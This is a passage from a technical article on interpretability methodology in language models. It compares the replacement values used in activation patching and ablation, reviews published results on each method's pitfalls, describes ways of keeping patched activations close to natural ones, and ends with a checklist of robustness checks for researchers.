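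| Mean (4) | 1 | 1 |
| Value from a random input | 2 | 0 |
| Value from the matched prompt | 4 | 0 |
| Optimal constant | 1 | 0 |

In the right-hand column, the network outputs 1 whether the component writes 3 or 5. Replacing that value with zero, noise or the mean still changes the output, because later layers then receive a number that the component never writes.

The left-hand column shows that different replacement values can produce different effects even when later layers respond normally. Resampling has twice the effect of the mean because it inserts the wrong number half the time. The matched prompt has an even larger effect because it always inserts the wrong number.

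### Noise and token replacement gave different answers

To look for the layers that recall facts, Meng and colleagues, who developed ROME, added noise to the subject of a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and then restored clean activations. They concluded that recall depends mostly on early and middle MLP layers at the subject's last token. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested whether this conclusion depended on the noise. They built 145 pairs of factual prompts for GPT-2 XL and corrupted each prompt either with noise or by replacing its subject with the subject of the other prompt in the pair, such as "The Colosseum".

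Restoring five neighbouring MLP layers at a time gave a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but a hardly visible one with token replacement. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. But token replacement produced stronger peaks than noise on some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J.

The two methods also detected different heads in the indirect object task. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second mention of the repeated name and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When they measured effects on the probability of the correct name, token replacement detected three of the four S-Inhibition Heads and neither of the two main Duplicate Token Heads, while noise detected two S-Inhibition Heads and one Duplicate Token Head. Noise also made head 0.10 appear to harm performance, although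 this head normally helps by detecting the repeated name. On clean prompts it attends from the second mention of the name to the first, but noise largely removed this pattern.

Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise was breaking the mechanism as well as removing information, so they examined the Name Mover Heads. On 500 clean prompts, these heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name. Token replacement kept this pattern but swapped the names. With noise, the heads put 0.26 on the right name and 0.21 on the other. This is weak evidence of a broken mechanism, because a working head with no information about which name to avoid would also split its attention between the two names.

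In a second, more convincing test, the researchers restored the clean outputs of the S-Inhibition Heads, which steer the Name Movers away from the incorrect name. After token replacement, this brought the logit difference back to 1.04, where 1 is full recovery, and nearly restored the attention pattern. After noise, the logit difference reached only 0.49 and the attention pattern did not recover. The researchers had restored the S-Inhibition signal, so its loss cannot explain the failure. The noise had probably disturbed some other input to the Name Movers.

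They call the evidence tentative and do not claim that results from noise are illusions. They recommend token replacement whenever possible, because it gives the model an ordinary prompt. The corrupted run then contains only natural activations, although the patched run still mixes activations from two prompts.

With token replacement, the experimenter must still choose which tokens to replace. Corrupting the second mention of the repeated name missed most of the three Name Movers, but corrupting the two names in the opening clause revealed all of them with almost every method tested. The first experiment traces how the model detects which name is repeated, and the second traces the names themselves.

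### The case for resampling

*Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses resampling to test a complete explanation of a network's behaviour. The researchers replace every activation the explanation allows them to. If a unit supposedly records only whether a number is greater than 3, they can use its activation from any other input with the same answer. If a unit supposedly plays no part, they can use its activation from any input. The model's average loss should stay the same if the explanation is correct.

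The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* gives three objections to replacing the activations of supposedly irrelevant units with zeros or means. The first is that both can take the model off-distribution in an arbitrary way, as in the right-hand column of the table. The second is that the effect on measured performance is then unpredictable. For example, if an unnatural mean happens to make a model's numerical answers larger, mean ablation will appear to harm the model on data where its answers are usually too high and improve it where they are too low, even if the component is irrelevant in both cases.

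The third objection is that a constant removes variation that the model may depend on. The appendix describes a hypothetical model trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. The model normally uses modules M1 and M2, but if M2 is switched off it uses M3 instead and performs almost as well. Setting M2 to zero triggers this backup, so M2 looks irrelevant. Resampling M2 gives the model wrong information from a module that still appears to be working, and performance falls.

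A false explanation can also pass a resampling test. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* describes a model that adds up a list of numbers but always overshoots by 2. The last number in the list is either −1 or 1, and the false explanation is that the model ignores it. If we replace the last number at random, a quarter of the answers become exactly right, a quarter overshoot by 4 and half still overshoot by 2. The average error remains 2, so the explanation passes.

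The post recommends checking the loss on individual inputs. Comparing each answer with the model's original answer would also expose the problem, since half the answers change by 2. This kind of cancellation is more likely when the model performs the task badly, because replacements then have more room to improve some answers while worsening others.

### A defence of the mean

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) directly answer the objections to mean ablation in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small language models on Python code with most weights forced to zero, so that each neuron had few connections. For each of 20 simple tasks, an optimiser then searched for the smallest set of units that could do the task while every other unit was fixed at its average over the training data. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those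 in ordinary models with the same training loss.

Gao and colleagues argue that an unnatural average in an excluded unit matters only if the circuit depends on that unit. Even then, they expect it to harm performance much more often than improve it, so a circuit that still works has passed a demanding test. They accept that removing variation could hide the circuit's dependence on an excluded unit. To reduce that risk, they also ablate the circuit itself and confirm that performance collapses.

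This is a good reply for a circuit that the researchers chose in advance. It is weaker for a circuit found by an optimiser, because the optimiser keeps the rare averages that help and discards the ones that do harm. Learned subspace patches have a similar weakness.

The additional check would also miss the error in the dropout example. Suppose the optimiser chose M1 and M3 as the circuit and held M2 at its average. The circuit would work because M3 takes over from M2. Ablating M1 and M3 would destroy performance because the model needs M1. The circuit would pass both tests, although the intact model uses M2.

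Gao and colleagues found resampling much harder to satisfy than mean ablation, and they say that their circuits are not fully faithful by the standard of causal scrubbing.

They prefer the mean to matched prompts because it finds parts of a circuit that matched prompts miss. In one of their tasks, the model has to remember whether a variable is a set or a string. The two prompts in each pair use the same variable name, so the part of the model that copies the name to the final token has the same activations in both. Patching between the prompts changes nothing there, even though the model needs the name to complete the task. Matched prompts gave good scores more easily, but the researchers found the resulting circuits unsatisfying.

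### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson describe two ways a replacement can damage performance. Deletion removes information that the model needed from the component, while spoofing inserts information that misleads the rest of the model. A spoofed value may make the model treat the input as a different one, or conflict with the other components and produce a state that no training input produced.

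They want to measure deletion alone, so they ask how well the model could have performed without the component's information. Their measure is the ablation loss gap, the average distance between the ablated model's predictions and the original model's. (In their language model experiments the distance is the KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they separate.)

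Their proof covers every method whose replacement value is independent of the input, including zero, mean and random resampling. Let g(a) be the loss gap when the component is always set to a. Zero ablation gives g(0), and mean ablation gives g at the mean. Resampling draws a different value each time, so its gap is an average of g over those values. Optimal ablation uses the constant that minimises g. An average of g cannot be lower than that minimum, so optimal ablation has the smallest gap of these methods. In the left-hand column of the earlier table, g(a) = (a − 4)² + 1, so the minimum is 1 at a = 4, while resampling averages g(3) and g(5), which are both 2.

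The proof does not cover matched prompts or noise, because both let some information about the original input through.

Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small's attention heads and MLP layers, using the indirect object task. To make their matched prompts, they replaced the names with different ones chosen at random.

| Replacement | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median component) | Rank correlation with matched prompts |
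|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Random resampling | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over matched prompts | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Matched prompt | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

If a component's optimal gap were 0.010, these ratios would give gaps of about 0.090 with zero, 0.030 with the mean and 0.056 with resampling. Li and Janson attribute all of the excess over the optimal gap to spoofing, because the optimal constant does less damage yet carries no more information about the input. They conclude that earlier methods mostly measured spoofing.

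That follows from their definitions, but the excess does not measure off-distribution behaviour. In the left-hand column of the earlier table, half of the resampling effect counts as spoofing, although the inserted value is natural and the later layers pass it on. The percentages do not distinguish this ordinary misinformation from cases where contradictory information makes later layers malfunction.

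### Doing little damage is not the same as staying natural

The search for an optimal constant minimises the change in output without requiring the constant to resemble a natural activation. Even in the simplest example, the best constant was 4, a value the component never produces.

A constant can also do little damage because it activates a pathway that real inputs never use. Suppose two components both write the same number, again 3 or 5. Later layers output the first component's number unless it exceeds 5, in which case they output the second's. On real inputs, the output always comes from the first component. If we set that component to 6, the network switches to the second one and every output is still correct. The optimal gap is therefore 0, whereas mean ablation gives a mean squared error of 1.

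The network could have performed perfectly without the first component, so optimal ablation answers Li and Janson's question correctly. But it would mislead someone who wanted to know which component produces the output on real inputs.

The risk is greater when researchers ablate most of a model at once. A constant cannot carry information about the input, but many constants fitted together can change how the remaining components process it. For indirect object identification, Li and Janson searched for circuits with 1,000 edges (connections between components). With optimal constants outside the circuit, the loss gap was 32% lower than with matched prompts, 62% lower than with means and 88% lower than with resampling. They take this as evidence that small circuits explain more of the behaviour than earlier tests suggested. But the constants may also have helped the circuits do the task.

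Li and Janson also argue for optimal ablation from the circuit that Wang and colleagues traced by hand. If that circuit contains the right components, it should score well on a good measure, and it did so only under optimal ablation. With optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a gap only 29% lower than the hand-traced circuit's. With the other replacement values, circuits with fewer edges had gaps 84% to 85% lower. The argument is reasonable but indirect, because Wang and colleagues had relied on patching and mean ablation to trace and test the circuit.

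Li and Janson also repeated the search for factual recall in GPT-2 XL, using a fitted constant instead of noise in the subject's embeddings. The constant separated important layers from unimportant ones more sharply. Restoring the attention outputs of layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability of the right answer, while the highest figure with noise was 20.2%. Around layers 15 to 23, restoration recovered an average of 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise.

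The fitting may explain part of the higher peak, because the researchers trained each constant to make the restored run as accurate as possible. But fitting alone is unlikely to explain the contrast between layers. They trained constants the same way for layers 15 to 23, where almost nothing recovered, and they tested on prompts they had not used for training.

### How far conclusions move

Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit accounted for 87% of the model's logit difference when they replaced everything outside it with averages. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that this score depends heavily on details of the test. The score was systematically lower when they resampled from the corrupted prompts instead of averaging over them, and it rose when they averaged over more prompts. The median score was well above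 100% when they ablated the connections outside the circuit, rather than whole components, and kept to the token positions that Wang and colleagues had specified.

Some of these differences arise because the tests require different things of a circuit. Miller and colleagues demonstrate this with a small Tracr model, whose correct program they know. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection supplies only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. A circuit needs this connection under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but not under resampling, which leaves it intact.

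An earlier study defined the true circuit by zero ablation but searched for it with resampling, and its three search algorithms appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used resampling both to define the circuit and to search for it, all three algorithms recovered it perfectly.

They conclude that the replacement value partly defines the task. For the sentence about Mary and John, they suggest zero ablation if the task should include the mechanism that decides a name comes next, and mean ablation if that decision is taken as given. The second suggestion depends on which prompts are averaged. A mean over similar sentences preserves the information that a name is due, but a mean over ordinary text would remove most of it.

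Broader conclusions can be more stable. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied circuits for six tasks in five models with between two and four billion parameters. They tested whether ablating a task's own circuit reduces accuracy on that task more than ablating other tasks' circuits. The specificity gap is the extra loss in accuracy, in percentage points. They first replaced the ablated activations with zeros, then repeated the experiments with averages over corrupted prompts. EAP-IG and RelP choose circuits by using gradients to estimate patching effects.

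| Units in the circuit | Selection method | Specificity gap with zeros | Specificity gap with means | Correlation between accuracy drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | EAP-IG | 0.7 | 1.6 | 0.97 |
| Heads and MLP layers | RelP | 5.4 | 6.9 | 0.97 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 29.4 | 36.1 | 0.86 |
| Neurons | RelP | 26.8 | 30.7 | 0.80 |

With either value, circuits of neurons were much more specific to their tasks than circuits of heads and MLP layers. Changing the value affected individual results more than the averages. For neurons chosen by EAP-IG in Llama-3.2-3B, the gap rose from 19.9 points with zeros to 32.2 with means. The selection method strongly affected which components a circuit contained. For the same task, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits of heads and MLP layers shared on average only 23% of the components that appeared in either.

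The agreement supports a large difference between two kinds of circuit, but the test was fairly mild. Zeros and means are both constants, and Li and Subramani changed the value used to evaluate the circuits but not the method used to select them. They did not repeat the experiments with resampling or optimal constants. Miller and colleagues were checking a precise percentage for a single circuit, which is a much more fragile result.

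### Which value suits which claim

Matched prompts suit a claim about how the model distinguishes two cases, such as which name a sentence repeats. They hold most of the context fixed and keep the rest of the run relatively consistent with the patch. But they cannot reveal anything the two prompts share, so a claim to have found everything the task needs requires an average over a broader set of text, or zeros if the circuit must also supply information that never varies.

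Resampling a component's activation is a stricter test of whether its variation is irrelevant than replacing the activation with a constant. The researcher should compare outputs on each input separately, so that improvements on some inputs cannot cancel errors on others. If resampling changes the output, part of the change may come from the false information in the resampled activation, so the size of the change overstates what the model loses when the component's information is merely absent.

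An optimal constant measures that loss better, and a large gap under that constant is more informative than a small one. If the optimiser has searched well, a large gap means that no constant, natural or unnatural, can replace the component, so the component's variation must affect the output. A small gap may mean that the component is unimportant, that another component can replace it, or that the constant has activated a hidden pathway. Checking whether the constant lies near natural activations would help to separate these explanations.

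Matched prompts are not always available. The two prompts normally need the same number of tokens, with corresponding words in the same positions, so a three-token subject needs a three-token substitute of the same kind. Some tasks have a convenient neutral version. For a prompt that says a war started in 1812 and breaks off after the "18" of the year it ended, researchers change the start year to 1801, which makes nearly every two-digit ending acceptable. Li and Janson point out that each new task needs its own way of constructing a pair, and that broad behaviours may have no suitable pair at all. For example, predicting the next word of ordinary text depends on many features of the context, so no single change removes what matters and leaves the rest alone.

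Resampling, means and optimal constants are still available in those cases because they need only a collection of inputs. Zhang and Nanda allow noise as a fallback when the tokens do not align or have no natural substitutes. Their failed restoration is a good reason to first check that later heads still respond normally in the noisy run.

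## Keeping interventions close to natural activations, and checking what they rely on

A well-chosen replacement value can make a patch less disruptive, but it doesn't limit how far the patched activation is from natural ones. Researchers have tried to add such a limit, either during the direction search in methods such as DAS or after the edit.

### Training a patch to land near natural activations

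Ordinary DAS trains a direction only to produce the predicted output. Grant and colleagues add the counterfactual latent loss, which also trains the direction to produce patched vectors that resemble natural activations. To build the target for this loss, the researcher works out which variable values the patched state should have, finds real inputs with those values and averages their activations at the site. For example, in the task of comparing two pairs of objects, if a patch is meant to make the left pair unequal and leave the right pair equal, the target is the average activation over real inputs with an unequal left pair and an equal right pair.

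With ĥ as the patched vector and h_CL as the target, the loss is:

L_CL = ½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL)

The first term penalises distance from the target, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction as the target. A perfect match gives a value of −0.5. Training minimises εL_CL + L_DAS, where L_DAS is the usual DAS loss and ε sets the weight of L_CL.

We can calculate the loss for the three-unit network when we patch from input 5 into input 1. The target is (5, 0, 5), the natural activation for 5.

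| Direction patched | Patched vector | Output | L_CL |
|---|---|---|---|
| First unit (disconnected) | (5, 0, 1) | 1 | 7.58 |
| Third unit (carries the signal) | (1, 0, 5) | 5 | 7.58 |
| Illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 | 11.62 |
| Natural difference (1, 0, 1)/√2 | (5, 0, 5) | 5 | −0.5 |

The loss penalises the illusory direction most, as we would hope. But it penalises the natural difference less than the third unit, even though half of the natural difference's squared length lies along a unit the output doesn't depend on. Patching along the natural difference recreates the run on the input 5, so it cannot show which unit carries the signal.

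An averaged target may also be unnatural. In the mean-difference example, the average of the two class A vectors is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). The network assigns this vector to class B, so a patch that matched the target perfectly would fail to produce class A.

Grant and colleagues first added the loss to Boundless DAS on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model. At small values of ε, interchange intervention accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly while the earth mover's distance fell. Few inputs in the dataset had exactly the required variable values, so the researchers generated an extra token sequence for each patch to supply a target. This is impossible if two variables always change together on real inputs, because no input can supply a target in which only one has changed, yet patching is most useful for separating such variables.

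They also tested a variant that compares the patched vector with the target only inside the subspaces that DAS has assigned to the variables. It applies the same formula to each subspace and adds the results, and it can replace the usual DAS loss. In the three-unit network, which has one variable, the variant gives all four directions in the table the same score of −0.5. Each patch copies the right value along its own direction, and the variant measures nothing else, so it misses the mismatch that makes the illusory patch unnatural.

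On synthetic data, the variant kept patched activations closer to natural ones along the features that mattered. Grant and colleagues trained a small classifier on simulated activations with 16 dimensions of noise and two meaningful features that defined ten classes. Along those two features, the earth mover's distance between patched and natural activations was 0.032 with the usual loss and 0.007 with the variant. Accuracy was above 99% with both.

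To test transfer, they trained DAS on one group of four classes and evaluated it on another group with different spacing. The variant transferred better than the usual loss. Across 30 training runs, a larger distance in training predicted lower accuracy on the other group (R² = 0.73). The slope was −0.34, so an extra 0.1 of distance was associated with a drop in accuracy of about 3.4 percentage points. However, some runs used the usual loss, some the variant and some both, so the regression does not isolate the effect of distance.

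Grant and colleagues say that minimising divergence "only reduces the risk surface" and may leave hidden pathways in place. They also note that they tested the variant only in a narrow set of simple settings and that it reduces both harmless and harmful divergence.

### Penalising unusual activity in later layers

Liu and Chen tried adding a penalty to the DAS training loss based on MLP activations after the patched site. The penalty is five times the average relative distance between these activations and the subspace they occupy on natural runs with the intended answer.

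The penalty was tested on GPT-2 small with planted pathways. The table gives the results for the gender task, including those for restricted DAS, which excludes most of the natural signal. A success is pathway-dominated if it relied mainly on the planted pathways.

| Search and pathway family | Success rate without penalty | Success rate with penalty | Pathway-dominated successes without penalty | Pathway-dominated successes with penalty |
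|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DAS, silent | 98.0% | 87.0% | 98.5% | 4.5% |
| Ordinary DAS, hijack | 94.0% | 88.0% | 100% | 4.7% |
| Ordinary DAS, distributed | 96.0% | 89.0% | 100% | 4.5% |
| Restricted DAS, silent | 52.5% | 41.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Restricted DAS, hijack | 66.0% | 17.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Restricted DAS, distributed | 34.5% | 30.0% | 100% | 92.3% |

The penalty lowered ordinary DAS's success rate by 6 to 11 percentage points and removed nearly all of its dependence on the planted pathways. Restricted DAS could not use the genuine signal, so it had no natural mechanism to switch to. It succeeded less often with the penalty, but at least 92% of its remaining successes were still dominated by the planted pathways.

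The same problem could arise when a researcher searches a site that plays no part in the behaviour, which is probably true of the layer 8 MLP in Makelov and colleagues' experiment. Liu and Chen advise against trusting restricted searches even when they include the penalty.

The experiment also does not test in-range pathways, because DAS did not rely on them in these runs even without the penalty. Liu and Chen have tried the penalty only on GPT-2 small. The penalty measures only MLP activations, so it may miss a pathway that runs through attention.

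### Moving an edited activation back towards natural ones

Another approach is to correct the activation after editing it. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, do this with a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn noise into realistic data. They trained theirs on a billion residual stream activations from the middle layer of a Llama model. In training, they mix an activation z with random noise n:

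z_t = (1 − t)z + tn

At t = 0 the mixture is the original activation, and at t = 1 it is pure noise. The diffusion model learns to predict n − z, the direction from the activation z to the noise n, so that it can move a mixture back toward the activation.

To correct an edited activation, the researchers rescale it, mix it with an equal weight of noise (t = 0.5), and use the diffusion model to remove the noise in 20 steps. The noise hides some details of the edit, and the diffusion model fills them in with values typical of natural activations. Starting with more noise corrects the activation more strongly but loses more of the original information.

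Suppose an activation is a single number that is 1 on half of real inputs and −1 on the other half, and an edit sets it to 3. After mixing, it is 1.5 plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. An ideal diffusion model moves positive mixtures to 1 and negative ones to −1, so the edited value nearly always becomes 1, keeping its sign but losing its excess size.

But the same procedure turns an unedited 1 into −1 about 16% of the time. An edited value of 0.2 becomes 1 in 58% of cases and −1 in the other 42%, so the correction replaces a weak signal with a strong one that may have the wrong sign. Such reversals should be rarer in real activations, where many coordinates can carry the same feature, but some information is still lost. When Luo and colleagues applied the procedure to unedited activations in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the model's loss on ordinary text rose by 0.051, compared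 with 0.198 for reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder.

The researchers tested the correction on activation steering, using sparse autoencoder features, persona traits and positive or negative sentiment. A language model rated most of the outputs for fluency and for how strongly they expressed the intended concept. With the correction, steering expressed the concept more strongly at the same level of fluency. This is good evidence for using the correction to control a model, but the researchers did not test whether it makes conclusions from patching more accurate. Fluent text also does not show that the model used its natural mechanism.

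A correction could undo the separation that the patch was meant to create. In the three-unit network, the nearest natural point to both (1, 0, 5) and (5, 0, 1) is (3, 0, 3). Projecting onto that point changes the outputs from 5 and 1 to 3 in both cases. Patching the disconnected first unit then seems to have an effect, because the projection also changes the third unit to make the two equal again. A diffusion model does more than find the nearest point, but it also favours values that occur together naturally.

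Hinjos and Urcelay (2026), in *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*, steered a protein language model towards properties such as hydrophobicity and found that the correction shifted these properties even without steering. They subtracted this shift from the results they reported for each steering direction. To control for the same effect, a researcher who projects patched activations also needs to project the unpatched ones and measure how far the output moves.

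They also found that the correction restored a steered activation to a typical state, but the benefit did not last through many rounds of rewriting the protein. When they ran the finished sequences through the model again, the activations were no more natural than those from steering without the correction. The researchers attribute this to the rewriting procedure, which an ordinary patch does not involve. But a patched run can also become unnatural after the corrected site. The diffusion model of Luo and colleagues processes one token at a time, so it cannot detect when a vector that is natural on its own conflicts with the rest of the prompt.

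*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) steers along a curved surface fitted to natural activations, so it needs no separate correction. On questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, this kept the model's outputs close to its natural range of behaviour, while steering in a straight line took them far outside it. This result also doesn't show which mechanism produced the output.

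### Why closeness at the site is not enough

None of these site-based methods can distinguish the two patches in the mean-difference example, although only the first works through a hidden pathway. The patched vectors, (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) and (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5), are equally far from the natural class A vectors, have the same counterfactual latent loss of −0.34 and project to the same point.

Keeping a patch close to natural activations limits the size of any unnatural change but not how strongly later layers respond to it. In Liu and Chen's planted benchmark, patches that succeeded through the wrong mechanism were often closer to natural activations than those that succeeded through the right one. A penalty on later layers addresses their response more directly, but only for the kinds of activity it measures.

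### Checks to run and report

Researchers can test what a patch's effect relies on, whether or not they constrain the patch. Kadu and colleagues recommend that researchers record the internal states that patches produce as well as the outputs, and state whether they set their criteria before or after inspecting the data. The checks below start with the patched activation and then move to the computation that follows it.

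1. **A natural baseline for distance.** Measure how far the patched activation lies from a sample of natural ones, and compare this with the distances of other natural activations from the same sample. If the patch copies a whole natural vector, measure a later layer, where the two runs have mixed. A pass means only that this measure finds nothing unusual. A failure means that the state is unusual, but the patch may still be harmless. In a synthetic test by Liu and Chen, cut-offs that caught 90% of harmful patches also flagged 93% to 100% of harmless changes in the null-space. Overall scores need the same caution. Nadaf's library warns the user when it labels more than 30% of components "pernicious", but those labels may reflect little more than the size of each effect.

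2. **Control sites.** Make a change of similar size at a site that should not matter, preferably in a nearby layer. If DAS chose the original direction, run the same search at the control site. A pass means that only the intended site has the effect, which is evidence against general disruption but does not rule out a hidden pathway that starts there. If the control has a similar effect, the patch may be causing general disruption, or the control site may carry the same information. Either way, the experiment has not shown that the intended site is special. Kadu and colleagues add that a comparison is unresolved if the effects at either site are too close to numerical noise, which researchers can estimate by repeating the runs with a different batch size.

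3. **Other contexts.** Repeat the patch with new wording, names and surrounding text, and run natural inputs with the intended property in the same contexts. A pass means that the patched model behaves like the natural runs in every context tested. It cannot exclude a change in an untested context. If the patched model differs from the natural runs, the patch has not fully reproduced the natural state and may have opened a hidden pathway. If both change in the same way, the behaviour itself depends on context, and the claim should say so.

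4. **Both patching directions.** Measure the effects of noising and denoising. If they are similar, a single figure is a reasonable summary for those prompts, though a hidden pathway is still possible. If they differ, neither is necessarily wrong, but the researcher should report both and say which one the claim needs.

5. **Joint patches.** If an explanation predicts what happens when two components change, patch them together and apply the four-point test. A pass means that their effects add up, within a stated margin, over the states tested. A failure means that the effect of one depends on the other, so the researcher should report the joint effect instead of adding separate ones. It is worth reporting the largest departures as well as the typical size. In Kadu and colleagues' replication, every template met the 1% limit, but one case reached 6.86% of the Name Mover's full range of effects.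 Single and joint patches should also cover the same range of replacement values. In 105 of 185 runs, joint patching seemed worse than single-site patching at distinguishing some pair of hypotheses, but this fell to 9 when the researchers matched the ranges.

6. **A downstream clamp.** Repeat the patched run while keeping later neurons within the ranges they have on natural runs with the same answer, as Hidden-Pathway Contribution does. Liu and Chen suggest that separate natural prompts would give a stricter reference for these ranges than the prompts used for patching. A pass means that the answer did not depend on the clamped neurons leaving their natural ranges, but it leaves in-range pathways and attention untested. A failure means that the answer did seem to depend on out-of-range activity, which is a serious warning for a claim about the natural mechanism, though not proof. Comparing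 several versions of the test can help decide which cases to investigate first. Among the suspicious successes in unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about two thirds stayed above the cut-off when Liu and Chen also projected later activations onto the main natural directions, and about half did when they used nearby natural activations instead.
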